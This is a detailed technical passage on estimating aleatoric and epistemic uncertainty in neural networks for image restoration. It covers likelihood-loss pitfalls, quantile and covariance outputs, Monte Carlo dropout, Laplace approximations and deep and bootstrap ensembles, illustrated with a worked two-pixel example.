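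Seitzer and colleagues produced this failure on an easy task, in which the targets followed the curve 0.4 sin(2πx) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained on squared error learned the curve within 100,000 updates, but one trained on the likelihood still fitted part of it badly after ten million. The second network first learned roughly the best straight line and a variance that matched the residuals. This state is hard to leave because the errors above and below the line balance. The network then began to fit the curve from one end, and the predicted variance there collapsed. Dividing by the variance affects the mean as if points with a larger predicted variance were sampled less often. In the badly fitted part, the effective sampling probability fell from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred thousand.

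The correct curve still has the lowest possible loss, so the fault lies in the training. But someone who looked only at the finished network would see a confident prediction on one side and a large "aleatoric" variance on the other, where the real noise is just as small. In a second experiment, on predicting how a pushed object slides, the likelihood-trained network in effect failed to fit a fraction of the examples. Seitzer and colleagues found that these examples were the most important ones, because they captured the non-trivial physical interactions.

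### Remedies for the mean

Seitzer and colleagues multiply each example's loss by σ²ᵝ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. The training software treats this factor as a constant, so the network can't lower the loss by changing it. The derivative for the mean becomes

$$\frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}} .$$

With β = 0 this is the ordinary likelihood, and with β = 1 the mean trains as it would under squared error while the network still learns a variance. With β = 0.5 the residual is divided by the standard deviation, so the smooth and textured pixels above pull equally hard. Seitzer and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a starting point. Their root mean squared errors on three tasks were:

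| Task | Likelihood | β = 0.5 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding object | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | 0.0068 |
| Robot arm moving an object | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | 0.00103 |
| Distance from a photograph | 0.3854 | 0.3789 | 0.3776 |

The gain is large for the moving objects but under 2% for the photographs, which are the closest of the three to image restoration. For the photographs, β = 0.5 also gave a worse log-likelihood than the standard loss (−7.50 compared with −4.52), so the predicted distributions became less accurate overall even though their means improved. Squared error is still a strong choice if only the mean matters. In a comparison on twelve small benchmark datasets, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best method on all twelve, compared with seven for β = 0.5 and five for the standard likelihood.

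An exponent inside the loss doesn't necessarily have the same effect as Seitzer and colleagues' factor, which changes how errors are weighted only because the gradient calculation treats it as a constant. *OSCAR* (2026), which translates radar images into optical ones, has the network predict a confidence map, raises it to a power β, and uses the result both to weight the squared error and inside the logarithm. If the network is flexible enough, it can output whatever map gives the right inverse variance after the exponent is applied, so the weighting at the end of training is the same as it would be without β.

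A developer can also train the two outputs separately by fitting the mean with squared error, then freezing it and fitting the variance with the likelihood. The division by σ² then doesn't affect the mean. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026), which reconstructs images from the features a vision network extracts, trains its uncertainty network this way. Russell and Reale (2019) also froze their predictions in *Multivariate Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, but to compare several uncertainty estimates of the same errors. Separate training removes the protection against wrong labels, but this matters little in restoration when the targets are undamaged originals.

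*Uncertainty Quantification for EO Regression Tasks* (2026) estimates the heights of buildings and trees from Earth-observation data. It trains the mean and variance together but adds the root mean squared error of the mean to the loss, with a low weight, so that each pixel keeps some influence however large its predicted variance becomes. Another loss term compares edges to limit blur.

A learned variance does not guarantee a useful uncertainty map. *Mind the Residual Gap* (2026) reports that in downscaling, the recovery of fine detail from coarse data, per-pixel uncertainty maps showed no meaningful structure. A network could, however, quite reliably predict single numbers for a whole image, such as the mean absolute error or the 90th percentile of the error. The paper attributes the failure to the residuals themselves being misspecified, and argues that inferring where such errors fall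 is much harder than inferring how large they are.

### Variances that are too small

Training with this likelihood can also cause the opposite problem, where the learned variance is too small. A network that fits its training targets almost exactly has tiny residuals, so it learns a similarly small variance.

Suppose the developer of the two-pixel network gives it 49 useless inputs in addition to the camera's average, such as readings from unrelated pictures, and fits all 50 coefficients to 100 training pairs by least squares. Fitting k coefficients to N pairs leaves a mean squared training error of 0.5(1 − k/N), here 0.25. A variance learned from these residuals would be half the true aleatoric variance. The useless coefficients also make the predictions worse. If the extra inputs are normally distributed, the mean squared error on new pairs is about 1.0, four times the learned variance.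 With 100 coefficients, the training residuals would be zero, so the predicted variance could shrink to zero.

To correct this, the developer can learn the variance from residuals on pairs that the mean network did not train on. To use all the data, the developer can divide the pairs into ten parts, predict each part with a mean network trained on the other nine, and train the variance on all the resulting residuals. In the example, the squares of these residuals would average about 1.14. This is slightly more than the squared error of 1.0 that a network trained on all 100 pairs would have on new pictures, because each of the ten mean networks trains on only 90. However, the average is more than twice the aleatoric variance, because more than half of it comes from badly estimated coefficients.

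This failure is more likely when the training set is small. Ning and colleagues trained a network with 1.5 million weights on 800 high-resolution photographs, which contain more than a billion target pixels, far too many for the network to memorise. A network trained on a few dozen medical scans is at much greater risk.

### Giving uncertain pixels more weight

In super-resolution, the recovery of a large image from a small one, training with the Laplace likelihood made the restored images worse. Ning and colleagues trained a small version of EDSR, a standard super-resolution network, to enlarge images fourfold. They measured accuracy with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is in decibels and rises as the mean squared error falls. After 120,000 training steps on absolute error, the network reached 28.14 decibels on a test set of manga pages. With the Laplace likelihood it reached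 26.78, or roughly 37% more squared error. PSNR was lower with the likelihood on all five of their test sets.

Their explanation is that attenuation suits tasks in which an uncertain pixel is an unreliable one, such as recognising objects. In super-resolution the uncertain pixels are edges and textures, which matter most to the viewer. They therefore reversed the weighting. In the first step, the network learns a mean and a scale with a version of the Laplace likelihood that doubles the logarithmic term, which encodes an assumption that only a few pixels are uncertain. In the second step they freeze the scale and continue training the mean with

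$$L = (s - s_{\min})\,|y-\mu|, \qquad s = \ln b,$$

where s_min is the smallest value of s. The weight increases with the uncertainty, whereas under the likelihood it decreases. After 400,000 steps, this uncertainty-driven loss scored 29.77 decibels on the manga pages against 29.31 for plain absolute error, or about 10% less squared error. The gains on the other four sets were between 0.10 and 0.29 decibels.

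Ning and colleagues also tried other weights. Weighting by the network's actual errors improved results on the manga pages by 0.26 decibels, and weighting by the strength of the edges in the original improved them by 0.14, both less than weighting by the learned scale. Several other increasing functions of s worked nearly as well as the linear one.

Giving uncertain pixels more weight should not help if their uncertainty is purely aleatoric. A weight that depends only on the input doesn't change the best prediction for any input, since the median minimises the absolute error even when that error is multiplied by three. The improvement must come from pixels that the network could have restored better, which means that the learned scale included some of the network's avoidable error. The results for larger networks fit this reading. The full EDSR, with 43 million parameters, gained only 0.22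 decibels on the manga pages, where the small one gained 0.46.

The second step changes the mean but not the scale, so the uncertainty map still describes the errors the network made before that step. Anyone who wants to show the map beside the restored image should refit it. *Rethinking Exposure Correction for Spatially Non-uniform Degradation* (2026), on repairing photographs that are too dark or too bright in places, uses its map purely as training weights, not as a measure of difficulty. It also drops the assumption that uncertain regions are rare.

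### Quantiles and other output distributions

A variance gives the size of the typical error, but a user may want an interval. Quantile regression learns the ends of the interval directly. The τ-quantile is the value that the target falls below with probability τ, and the loss for an estimate q of it is

$$L_\tau = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q, \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

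For τ = 0.95, the loss is 19 times as large for an estimate that is too low as for one that is too high by the same amount, so 5% of the targets lie above the best estimate. A network with two such outputs, for τ = 0.05 and 0.95, gives a 90% interval. For the first of the two normally distributed pixels with a = 1, this interval runs from −0.16 to 2.16, which matches the interval calculated from the variance. For pixels that are either −1 or 1 and average 0, the quantiles are −1 and 1, while a normal distribution with the correct variance gives −1.64 and 1.64, which are outside the range of possible brightnesses.

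Quantile intervals can also be too narrow if the network overfits. Developers often correct them with conformal calibration, which widens or narrows the intervals until they contain the required share of targets in a separate set of images. *QUTCC* (2025), which combines quantile training with conformal calibration, argues that popular versions of this calibration ignore how pixels vary together and so produce larger intervals than necessary. The law of total variance has no counterpart for quantiles, so a developer who needs separate aleatoric and epistemic parts must also estimate variances.

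Other methods have the network predict a distribution other than the normal. Student's t-distribution has heavy tails, which allow for error in the predicted variance. In Seitzer and colleagues' comparison on twelve small datasets, its log-likelihood was statistically tied with the best on ten, compared with five for β = 0.5, although its means were often less accurate. For denoising, Zheng and colleagues describe an earlier method by Krull and co-workers that outputs a probability for each of the 256 brightness levels of a pixel. This method can represent a pixel that is either black or white but never grey, but it needs 256 outputs per pixel, while the normal distribution needs two.

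### Pixels that vary together

All these methods treat each pixel separately, so they miss the covariance of −0.5 between the two errors in the two-pixel problem. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* explains that variance maps overstate how many images are plausible, because correlated values fill less of the space of images than independent ones.

For a vector of outputs with a covariance matrix Σ, the likelihood loss becomes

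$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det\Sigma .$$

Russell and Reale had their network output a variance for each quantity and a correlation between −1 and 1 for each pair. With three or more quantities, these correlations can be inconsistent. For example, three quantities can't all have pairwise correlations of −0.9. A common solution is to output a Cholesky factor, a triangular matrix A that gives the covariance matrix Σ = AAᵀ, which is valid whenever A has a positive diagonal. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) uses this method to forecast several variables at each observation station. It notes that the loss is a strictly proper score, so the normal distribution closest to the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence has the lowest expected loss.

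The covariance matrix Σ of a 256 by 256 greyscale image has more than two billion distinct entries. *Structured Uncertainty Prediction Networks* (Dorta et al., 2018) introduced the first network that predicts a full covariance matrix for an image. To keep this manageable, it factors the inverse of Σ and sets most entries of the Cholesky factor to zero, so that only nearby pixels interact directly. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* factors Σ itself, so that drawing a plausible image takes one matrix multiplication.

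*UQ-Loc* (2026) predicts the position of each point in a laser scan, with a 3 × 3 covariance for the three coordinates. Training on the likelihood alone could make these covariances vary erratically between neighbouring points, so *UQ-Loc* adds a penalty that makes them smoother. The model represents how the errors in a point's coordinates are related, but not whether neighbouring points err in the same direction. The penalty doesn't add this information, because two neighbours can have identical variances and unrelated errors.

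A richer covariance can improve one measure of quality while worsening another. *ANaLOG* (2026), which restores images inside the compressed representation of another network, compared a separate variance for each position, a separate variance for each spatial frequency, and a small covariance matrix for each frequency. For images damaged by JPEG compression, PSNR rose at each step, from 23.9 to 26.3 to 27.1 decibels. For deblurring, the covariance matrices gave the most realistic results by a standard statistical measure, but the simplest model had the best PSNR, 27.3 decibels against 26.5.

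### Training without clean targets

The losses so far all need an undamaged original, which satellite operators don't have because no sharper picture of the same scene at the same moment exists. Zheng and colleagues instead train on bursts of several noisy, low-resolution frames that a satellite takes of the same place with slight shifts between them. They hold one frame back, and the network predicts a high-resolution mean and variance from the others. They then reduce the prediction to the held-back frame's resolution and use that frame as the target.

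This target has noise of its own. If the noise is independent of the input frames and has variance r, the residual has an expected square of σ² + r, so Zheng and colleagues put this sum into the likelihood:

$$L = \frac{(z-\mu)^2}{2(\sigma^2 + r)} + \frac{1}{2}\ln(\sigma^2 + r),$$

where z is the noisy target pixel. In the two-pixel problem, suppose the target for the first pixel is a noisy reading with r = 0.2. The residuals then have a variance of 0.7, and the loss is lowest at σ² = 0.5, the right answer. If the developer believes that r is 0.1, the network learns 0.6. The correction could wait until after training, but subtracting r from an imperfect estimate might leave a negative variance.

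This method works only if the held-back frames contain enough information to determine the mean and variance. If every frame of the two-pixel problem recorded only the average of the two pixels, the loss would depend only on the predicted average, and any variance for their difference would fit equally well. Zheng and colleagues shift the prediction at random by zero or one pixel in each direction before downsampling it, so that every high-resolution pixel is sometimes compared with a target. They prove that the true mean and variance are then the only solution, provided the noise estimate is correct. For a general linear degradation, they prove only that the true values are among the solutions.

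They tested the method on simulated bursts, where they could also train a second network on the clean originals. The network trained without clean targets reached a PSNR of 54.05 decibels, against 54.24 for the second network, and its variances matched the actual squared errors equally well. Its 90% intervals were about 9% narrower and probably understate the uncertainty slightly. In use, the network also receives the frame that training held back, which directly records one in four of the high-resolution pixels. At those pixels, the errors were smaller and the intervals about a quarter narrower, even though the network had never trained with that frame as an input. This suggests that the variances reflect real differences in error.

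### Reading the variance from a denoiser's derivative

For one kind of degradation, a network with no variance output at all is enough. Suppose that x = y + n, where n is normal noise with a known variance v, and let μ(x) = E[y|x] be the ideal denoiser, the function that squared error would produce with perfect training. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = v\,\mu'(x) .$$

The proof takes a few lines. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) is proportional to w = p(y) exp(−(x − y)²/2v), so μ(x) is the integral of yw divided by the integral of w. The derivative of w with respect to x is w(y − x)/v. The quotient rule then gives

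$$\mu'(x) = \frac{E[y(y-x)\mid x] - E[y\mid x]\,E[y-x\mid x]}{v} = \frac{E[y^2\mid x]-E[y\mid x]^2}{v},$$

because the terms that contain x cancel. The numerator is the variance.

We can check the formula on a clean pixel drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The ideal denoiser is then μ(x) = x/(1 + v), with derivative 1/(1 + v), so the formula gives a variance of v/(1 + v), which is the standard result for combining a normal prior with one normal measurement. If v = 0.25, the denoiser multiplies each reading by 0.8 and the remaining variance is 0.2. For a pixel that is equally likely to be −1 or 1, the ideal denoiser is tanh(x/v), and the formula gives a variance of 1 − μ(x)². With v = 0.25 again, the variance is 1 for a reading of 0, which is equally likely for either value, and about 0.001 for a reading of 1.

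With many pixels, the derivative becomes a matrix that contains the effect of every input pixel on every output pixel, and v times this matrix is the full posterior covariance. Running the denoiser on x and on x plus a small multiple of a pattern u, then dividing the difference between the two outputs by that multiple, gives the matrix times u without computing the whole matrix. Repeating this with the rescaled result in place of u leads to the pattern in which the plausible clean images differ most, such as an edge that moves sideways as a whole. Manor and Michaeli published a method of this kind for already trained denoisers in 2024.

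The identity requires normal noise of known variance, so it doesn't cover the two-pixel problem, where the camera adds no noise. It also holds exactly only for the ideal denoiser, and a trained network can be close to the ideal denoiser but have a very different derivative. If a network outputs 0.8x + 0.01 sin(50x) instead of the ideal 0.8x in the example with v = 0.25, its restored pixels are within 0.01 of the ideal ones, but the variance calculated from its derivative ranges from 0.075 to 0.325, when the true value is 0.2.

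## Estimating epistemic uncertainty from disagreement among networks

The two-pixel model has one weight, the slope w, whose posterior variance after N training pairs is about 1/N. A restoration network has millions of weights, and nobody can calculate their posterior. Practitioners instead produce several networks that fit the training data about equally well, run them on the same input, and use the variance of their predictions as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. They get these networks by varying the weights around one solution, changing the random seed, or changing the training data.

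### The sum over all possible networks

Bayes' rule gives the posterior over weights as

$$p(W \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid W)\,p(W)}{\int p(D \mid W')\,p(W')\,dW'} ,$$

where D is the training data. The numerator takes one pass through the data for any given setting of the weights. The denominator adds up the same quantity over every possible setting. With only ten trial values per weight, a network with 1.5 million weights has 10 to the power of 1.5 million settings. Some simple models have an exact formula for this integral, but Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that neural networks generally don't. They add that researchers also understand little about how to choose a meaningful prior for so many weights.

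Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids computing the denominator by comparing settings in pairs, because the denominator cancels from the ratio of two posterior probabilities. The algorithm moves randomly from one setting to another and, if it runs for long enough, visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. This takes a great deal of computing for a deep network. Gillis and Trappenberg report that researchers ran an accurate version at full scale to obtain a reference posterior, and that approximations that needed less computing often differed from it substantially.

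### Varying the weights around one solution

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(W) and adjusts q to bring it as close to the posterior as possible. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero only if two distributions are identical. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising

$$-E_{W \sim q}[\ln p(D \mid W)] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\big),$$

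which doesn't contain the denominator. The first term is low if networks drawn from q fit the data, and the second keeps q close to the prior. A common version gives each weight its own normal distribution, so the network has to learn a mean and a variance for every weight, twice as many parameters as before. To make a prediction, the developer draws several sets of weights from q and runs the network once with each.

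Suppose the prior for the slope between the two pixels is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The first term grows with the number of pairs while the second does not, and the best variance for q is 1/(N + 1), which is the exact posterior variance.

The method is less accurate when weights are correlated in the posterior, because independent normal distributions can't represent the correlation. Suppose a network has two inputs that usually agree closely, so that its two weights have a posterior correlation of −0.9 and a variance of v each. The true epistemic variance is 0.2v when both inputs are 1, and 3.8v in the very unusual case where one is 1 and the other −1. The best independent normal distributions give 0.38v in both cases, which is almost twice the true variance for the typical input but only a tenth of it for the unusual one.

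The Laplace approximation takes a trained network, treats its weights as the peak of the posterior, and fits a normal distribution that matches the curvature of the loss around them. If the loss rises steeply there, the data determine the weights well. The covariance Σ is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior. The two-pixel loss is a parabola in w with second derivative N, so the variance of w is again 1/N.

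To turn uncertainty about the weights into uncertainty about the output, the developer can draw sets of weights or replace the network with its straight-line approximation around the trained weights. If J is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, the epistemic variance is then

$$J^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma\,J .$$

For the two pixels J is just a, which gives a²/N.

The main difficulty is the size of the Hessian, which has more than two trillion entries for a network with 1.5 million weights. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) traces the method from MacKay's work in 1992 to versions with a manageable Hessian. The least demanding version keeps only the diagonal, which has the same flaw as the independent normal distributions above. MacKay advised against it, although *Laplace Redux* (2021) cites later work that found it usable in sufficiently deep networks.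 Kronecker factoring approximates each layer's Hessian by combining two smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, these matrices have two million entries in total, compared with a trillion in the layer's full Hessian. A third option treats only the last layer as uncertain. As Gillis and Trappenberg note, this leaves out uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers extract.

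### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout was already a common training technique when it became a way to estimate uncertainty. At every training step, it sets a random selection of units to zero, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. Dropout is normally turned off after training, but in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed keeping it on during prediction. The network processes the same input T times, with a new random selection of units dropped each time. The average output is the prediction, and the variance of the outputs is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. If the network also outputs a variance, the average of that variance over the T runs is the aleatoric part.

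They justify the method by variational inference. Switching off a unit sets all its outgoing weights to zero, so random dropout amounts to drawing the weights from a particular distribution q. They showed that ordinary dropout training, with a suitable penalty on large weights, approximately minimises the divergence between q and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model that puts a distribution directly on functions. The method therefore needs no extra parameters and works on any network already trained with dropout.

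Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and tested how they extrapolated. Far beyond the data, a network with ordinary dropout confidently predicted an implausible value. With Monte Carlo dropout, the prediction was still implausible, but its variance was large.

*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) lists two practical difficulties with dropout. Each layer may need its own drop rate, and there is no firm rule for finding it. The resulting networks also tend to be similar because they share most of their weights.

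### Kendall and Gal's measurements

In 2017, Kendall and Gal used Monte Carlo dropout to test whether the two uncertainties behave as their definitions require. Their network estimated the distance to every pixel in a photograph. They applied 20% dropout after each convolutional layer and ran the network 50 times on each image. They trained it on a quarter, a half and all of the Make3D training set, which has 400 photographs with distances measured by a laser scanner. They also tested it on NYUv2, a collection of indoor scenes not used in training.

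| Training data | Test data | Root mean squared error | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 5.76 | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 4.62 | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 3.87 | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | – | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | – | 0.461 | 4.87 |

More training data reduced the epistemic variance and left the aleatoric variance near 0.5. For the network trained on all of Make3D, the epistemic variance was 75% higher on the indoor scenes, and the aleatoric variance was slightly lower. The definitions predict these results, which did much to establish the method. But the epistemic variance is only meaningful relative to the same network's usual level. The network trained on all of Make3D had an epistemic variance of 4.87 on the unfamiliar indoor scenes, which is lower than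 the 7.73 that the network trained on a quarter of the data had on familiar scenes.

Kendall and Gal also sorted the pixels by each uncertainty and measured how accuracy improved as they discarded the most uncertain ones. The curves were almost the same for both, which they took to mean that the two measures rank pixels similarly. This evidence is indirect, because two different rankings can produce similar curves. Kendall and Gal suggested that when a network models only one kind of uncertainty, its estimate tends to compensate for the missing one.

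The learned variance added almost no computing time, but the dropout runs added a lot. One run took 150 milliseconds for an image of 640 by 480 pixels, so fifty runs could take about 7.5 seconds if done one after another. Gal and Ghahramani had pointed out that the runs can be done in parallel, but Kendall and Gal found this hard to do within the memory of a graphics processor. The runs take much less time if only the last few layers use dropout, since the earlier layers then need to run only once.

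### A drop rate that ignores the data

The two-pixel problem shows a flaw in dropout with a fixed rate. Suppose the developer fits y₁ ≈ wa with a 10% chance of dropping the input. When the input is dropped, the prediction is zero whatever w is, so only the other 90% of cases affect the fit, and w comes out near 1. At a = 1, the network predicts 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Averaged over dropout, the fitted line therefore has a slope of 0.9 instead of 1, and the variance of the prediction at a = 1 is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

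The dropout variance at input a is 0.09a² regardless of the number of training pairs, N, while the true epistemic variance is a²/N. Dropout therefore overstates the variance ninefold after 100 pairs and 900-fold after 10,000, and understates it after five. It still ranks inputs correctly here, because both variances are proportional to a².

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, derived the general result for a layer of K units that estimates a constant, correcting an earlier analysis by Osband. The dropout variance depends on the drop rate, K and the size of the estimate, but not on the number of training examples or how noisy they are. They checked this with 500 units, a 20% drop rate and 3,200 training values that averaged 10. The theory predicts a dropout variance of 0.050 regardless of the noise. They measured 0.058 when the values had a standard deviation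 of 1 and 0.076 when it was 10. The variance of an ordinary average of the 3,200 values would be a hundred times larger in the second case, rising from 0.0003 to 0.03.

The dropout variance grows with the square of the predicted value, so a restoration network with dropout just before its output might give a bright pixel more epistemic uncertainty than an equally well-learned dark one. Verdoja and Kyrki found that an offset in the last layer can instead make the variance disappear. When the target was constant apart from noise, the network learned to produce its whole prediction from the offset, which dropout doesn't affect. They suggest using dropout only in the inner layers if the outputs vary widely.

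Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved a related result for networks of any design. Copying every training example a thousand times doesn't change the average loss at any setting of the weights, so it doesn't change the best weights or the dropout variance either. A Bayesian posterior would narrow, because each copy would count as new evidence. Osband and colleagues concede that the example is somewhat contrived. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) attributes the problem to the form of q, whose drop rate and variances are fixed before training.

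The theorem is consistent with Kendall and Gal's measurements because new photographs, unlike copies, change the trained weights, which can reduce the effect of dropping a unit. But this reduction need not match how much the network has learned from the new data. In an experiment on diffusion MRI, for instance, the uncertainty estimated with fixed dropout did not shrink with more data.

### Learning the drop rate

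The defenders' reply is that nobody should fix the rate. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, agree that it has to fall towards zero as data accumulate, and they learn it together with the weights. For a layer with K inputs and drop rate r, the variational loss is

$$\text{average loss} + \frac{1}{N}\Big[\text{weight penalty} - K\,H(r)\Big], \qquad H(r) = -r\ln r - (1-r)\ln(1-r).$$

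The entropy H(r) is highest at r = 0.5, so the last term pushes the rate towards one half. The average loss pushes it down, because dropped inputs make predictions worse. As N grows, the factor 1/N weakens the entropy term and the rate falls. Training needs the derivative of the loss with respect to r, which doesn't exist for a unit that is either on or off. Gal and colleagues therefore multiply each unit by a random number that is nearly always close to 0 or 1 and depends smoothly on r.

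They tested this on a straight line with noise of standard deviation 1, using between 10 and 10,000 training points. As the data increased, the epistemic uncertainty fell and the estimated noise approached the true value. The learned rates started near 0.5 and ended between 0.2 and 0.4. On a set of road-scene photographs, learned rates matched the accuracy of a hand-tuned rate and improved calibration, without the repeated training that hand-tuning requires.

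A learned dropout rate falls as the training set grows, as it should, but not necessarily at the right speed. In the two-pixel problem, dropping the only input adds 0.5 to the expected loss for each training pair. Ignoring the small weight penalty, the best rate for N pairs is therefore about e^(−N/2). After ten pairs this gives an epistemic variance of 0.007, when the true value is 0.1, and after 100 pairs the variance is practically zero. Dropout can only keep the input or remove it, so it cannot represent a slope that is slightly uncertain.

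Spreading the same input over many units causes the opposite error. If the network receives 50 copies of a, the learned rate is 0.48 after 100 pairs and 0.085 after 10,000. The variance at a = 1 falls from 0.018 to 0.0019, about tenfold, when it should fall a hundredfold. Osband and colleagues make the same objection in general terms. They argue that learning the rate improves the approximation as data accumulate, but does not guarantee how quickly it converges or how close it gets to exact inference.

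### Starting from different seeds

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, argued that dropout with an untuned rate is better understood as averaging many networks than as Bayesian inference, since any sensible posterior has to depend on the data. They therefore trained a deep ensemble of separate networks, which have the same design and all use the full training set, but start from different random weights and process the examples in a different order. Each network outputs a mean and a variance and is trained on the negative log-likelihood, so the law of total variance gives both the aleatoric and the epistemic uncertainty.

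An ensemble usually has five networks, which need five times as much storage, training time and prediction time as one. Five is also a small sample for estimating a variance. If the networks' means are normally distributed, the estimate has a standard error of about 70% of the true variance, compared with 20% for 50 dropout runs. An epistemic map from a small ensemble can therefore look patchy just by chance. The formula that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use also underestimates the variance by 20% on average, because it divides by five instead of four.

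Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard because they outperformed approximate Bayesian methods in several independent comparisons. They attribute this to large networks having many good solutions separated by regions of high loss. Different seeds lead to different solutions, while dropout and the common variational methods explore only the area around one. They also mention evidence that the advantage shrinks once each network is properly calibrated.

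Ensembles that take less compute tend to lose this variety. A snapshot ensemble saves several versions of one network during a single training run, but these are usually variants of the same solution. BatchEnsemble gives each member a small modification of shared weights, and Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 finding that the members computed nearly the same function.

For the two pixels, a deep ensemble gives an epistemic variance of zero. Least squares has only one best slope for a given set of pairs, so every seed leads to the same line. This variance measures only how much the outcome of training depends on chance.

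### Changing the training data

The bootstrap instead trains each network on different data. For each network, the developer draws N examples at random, with replacement, from the N training examples, so some appear several times and others not at all. The networks trained on these samples form a bootstrap ensemble. The variance of their predictions estimates how much the prediction would have changed if the developer had collected different data. In the two-pixel problem, this variance is about 1/N, as it should be.

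Each bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, because the chance of never drawing a given one is (1 − 1/N)^N, or roughly 37%. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that training on such samples made their networks worse, so they gave every member the full data. A less drastic method keeps all the examples and gives each a random weight in the loss.

The methods give very different answers for the two pixels at a = 1:

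| Method | What varies | Training | Variance, 100 pairs | Variance, 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | Weights | Exact formula | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Variational, Laplace | Weights around one solution | One network | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Dropout, fixed 10% rate | Units switched off in one network | One network | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Deep ensemble | Random seeds | Several networks | 0 | 0 |
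| Bootstrap ensemble | Training data | Several networks | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The example favors the variational and Laplace methods because the true posterior has a single peak and is almost exactly normal. It is also the worst case for deep ensembles, since a real network has many solutions that training from different seeds can reach.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the seeds

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured the effects of seeds and data separately in real networks. Their analysis is frequentist, meaning it concerns how the result would vary across repeated data collection and training. They worked on classification and measured epistemic uncertainty with mutual information. They first proved that, with enough data, a bootstrap estimate approaches the mutual information under the true posterior, and that this mutual information falls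 in proportion to 1/N.

Next they divided the bootstrap estimate into a part due to the data and a part due to the random seeds. For three of their four tasks, they created 25 reweighted versions of the training set and trained 25 networks with different seeds on each, or 625 networks per task. For ImageNet, the largest, they trained 10 networks on each of 10 versions, or 100 in total. Disagreement among networks trained on the same version comes from the seeds. To isolate the effect of the data, they averaged the predictions for each version and compared the averages. They also trained an ordinary deep ensemble on the original data. The table gives the typical sizes of the data part and of the ordinary ensemble's estimate, both relative to the seed part.

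| Task | Training examples | Data part | Ordinary ensemble | Rank correlation of ensemble with seed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| News articles | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

In all four tasks, the seeds accounted for more of the disagreement than the data did, and the ordinary ensemble captured most of the disagreement due to the seeds. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they approximate the larger component of a correct estimate. By these ratios, the ordinary ensemble gives nearly 90% of the bootstrap total for CIFAR-10 but only about half for the skin lesions. The skin-lesion task had by far the smallest training set, and many medical restoration problems also have small training sets. However, its network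 was also unusual because only two small layers were trained from scratch.

The link to the Bayesian posterior is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The proof assumes that the model contains the true relation, that only one setting of the weights is best, and that training finds it. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the first two assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. When all three hold, as they do for the two pixels, the seeds make no difference, so the proof does not cover networks like those in the experiments, where the seed part dominates. All four tasks are also classification tasks, though Jain and Bates report that Jiménez and co-workers found that training randomness also dominates in regression.

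Jain and Bates suggest that a larger ensemble may help developers who want more certain predictions more than additional data would. Averaging M networks divides the variance due to the seeds by M. The disagreement among the members describes the error of a single network, so on this frequentist reading it overstates the error that the seeds cause in the averaged prediction. A Bayesian would treat the members as different hypotheses about the true relation and would not divide by M, because averaging hypotheses doesn't show which is right.

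### Why networks can agree far from the data

All these methods rely on the networks disagreeing about unfamiliar inputs, but ordinary training does not ensure that they will. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace slow engineering simulations, points out that neither dropout nor a deep ensemble compares a new input with the training inputs. The variance rises only if the networks' predictions happen to differ more, and developers have to check by experiment whether they do. If the predictions are strongly correlated, the variance can be small even when they are wrong.

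One reason the networks agree is that they share a design, which limits how they can extrapolate. Suppose the developer of the two-pixel network trains on 10,000 ordinary pictures, and very bright pictures always contain a lamp in the first pixel. When the average is 4, the correct answer is 6. Every line that fits the ordinary pictures has a slope very close to 1 and predicts about 4, so the epistemic variance is only 0.0016. The exact posterior gives the same variance because it covers only straight lines, so approximating it better would not help. More ordinary pictures would not help either.

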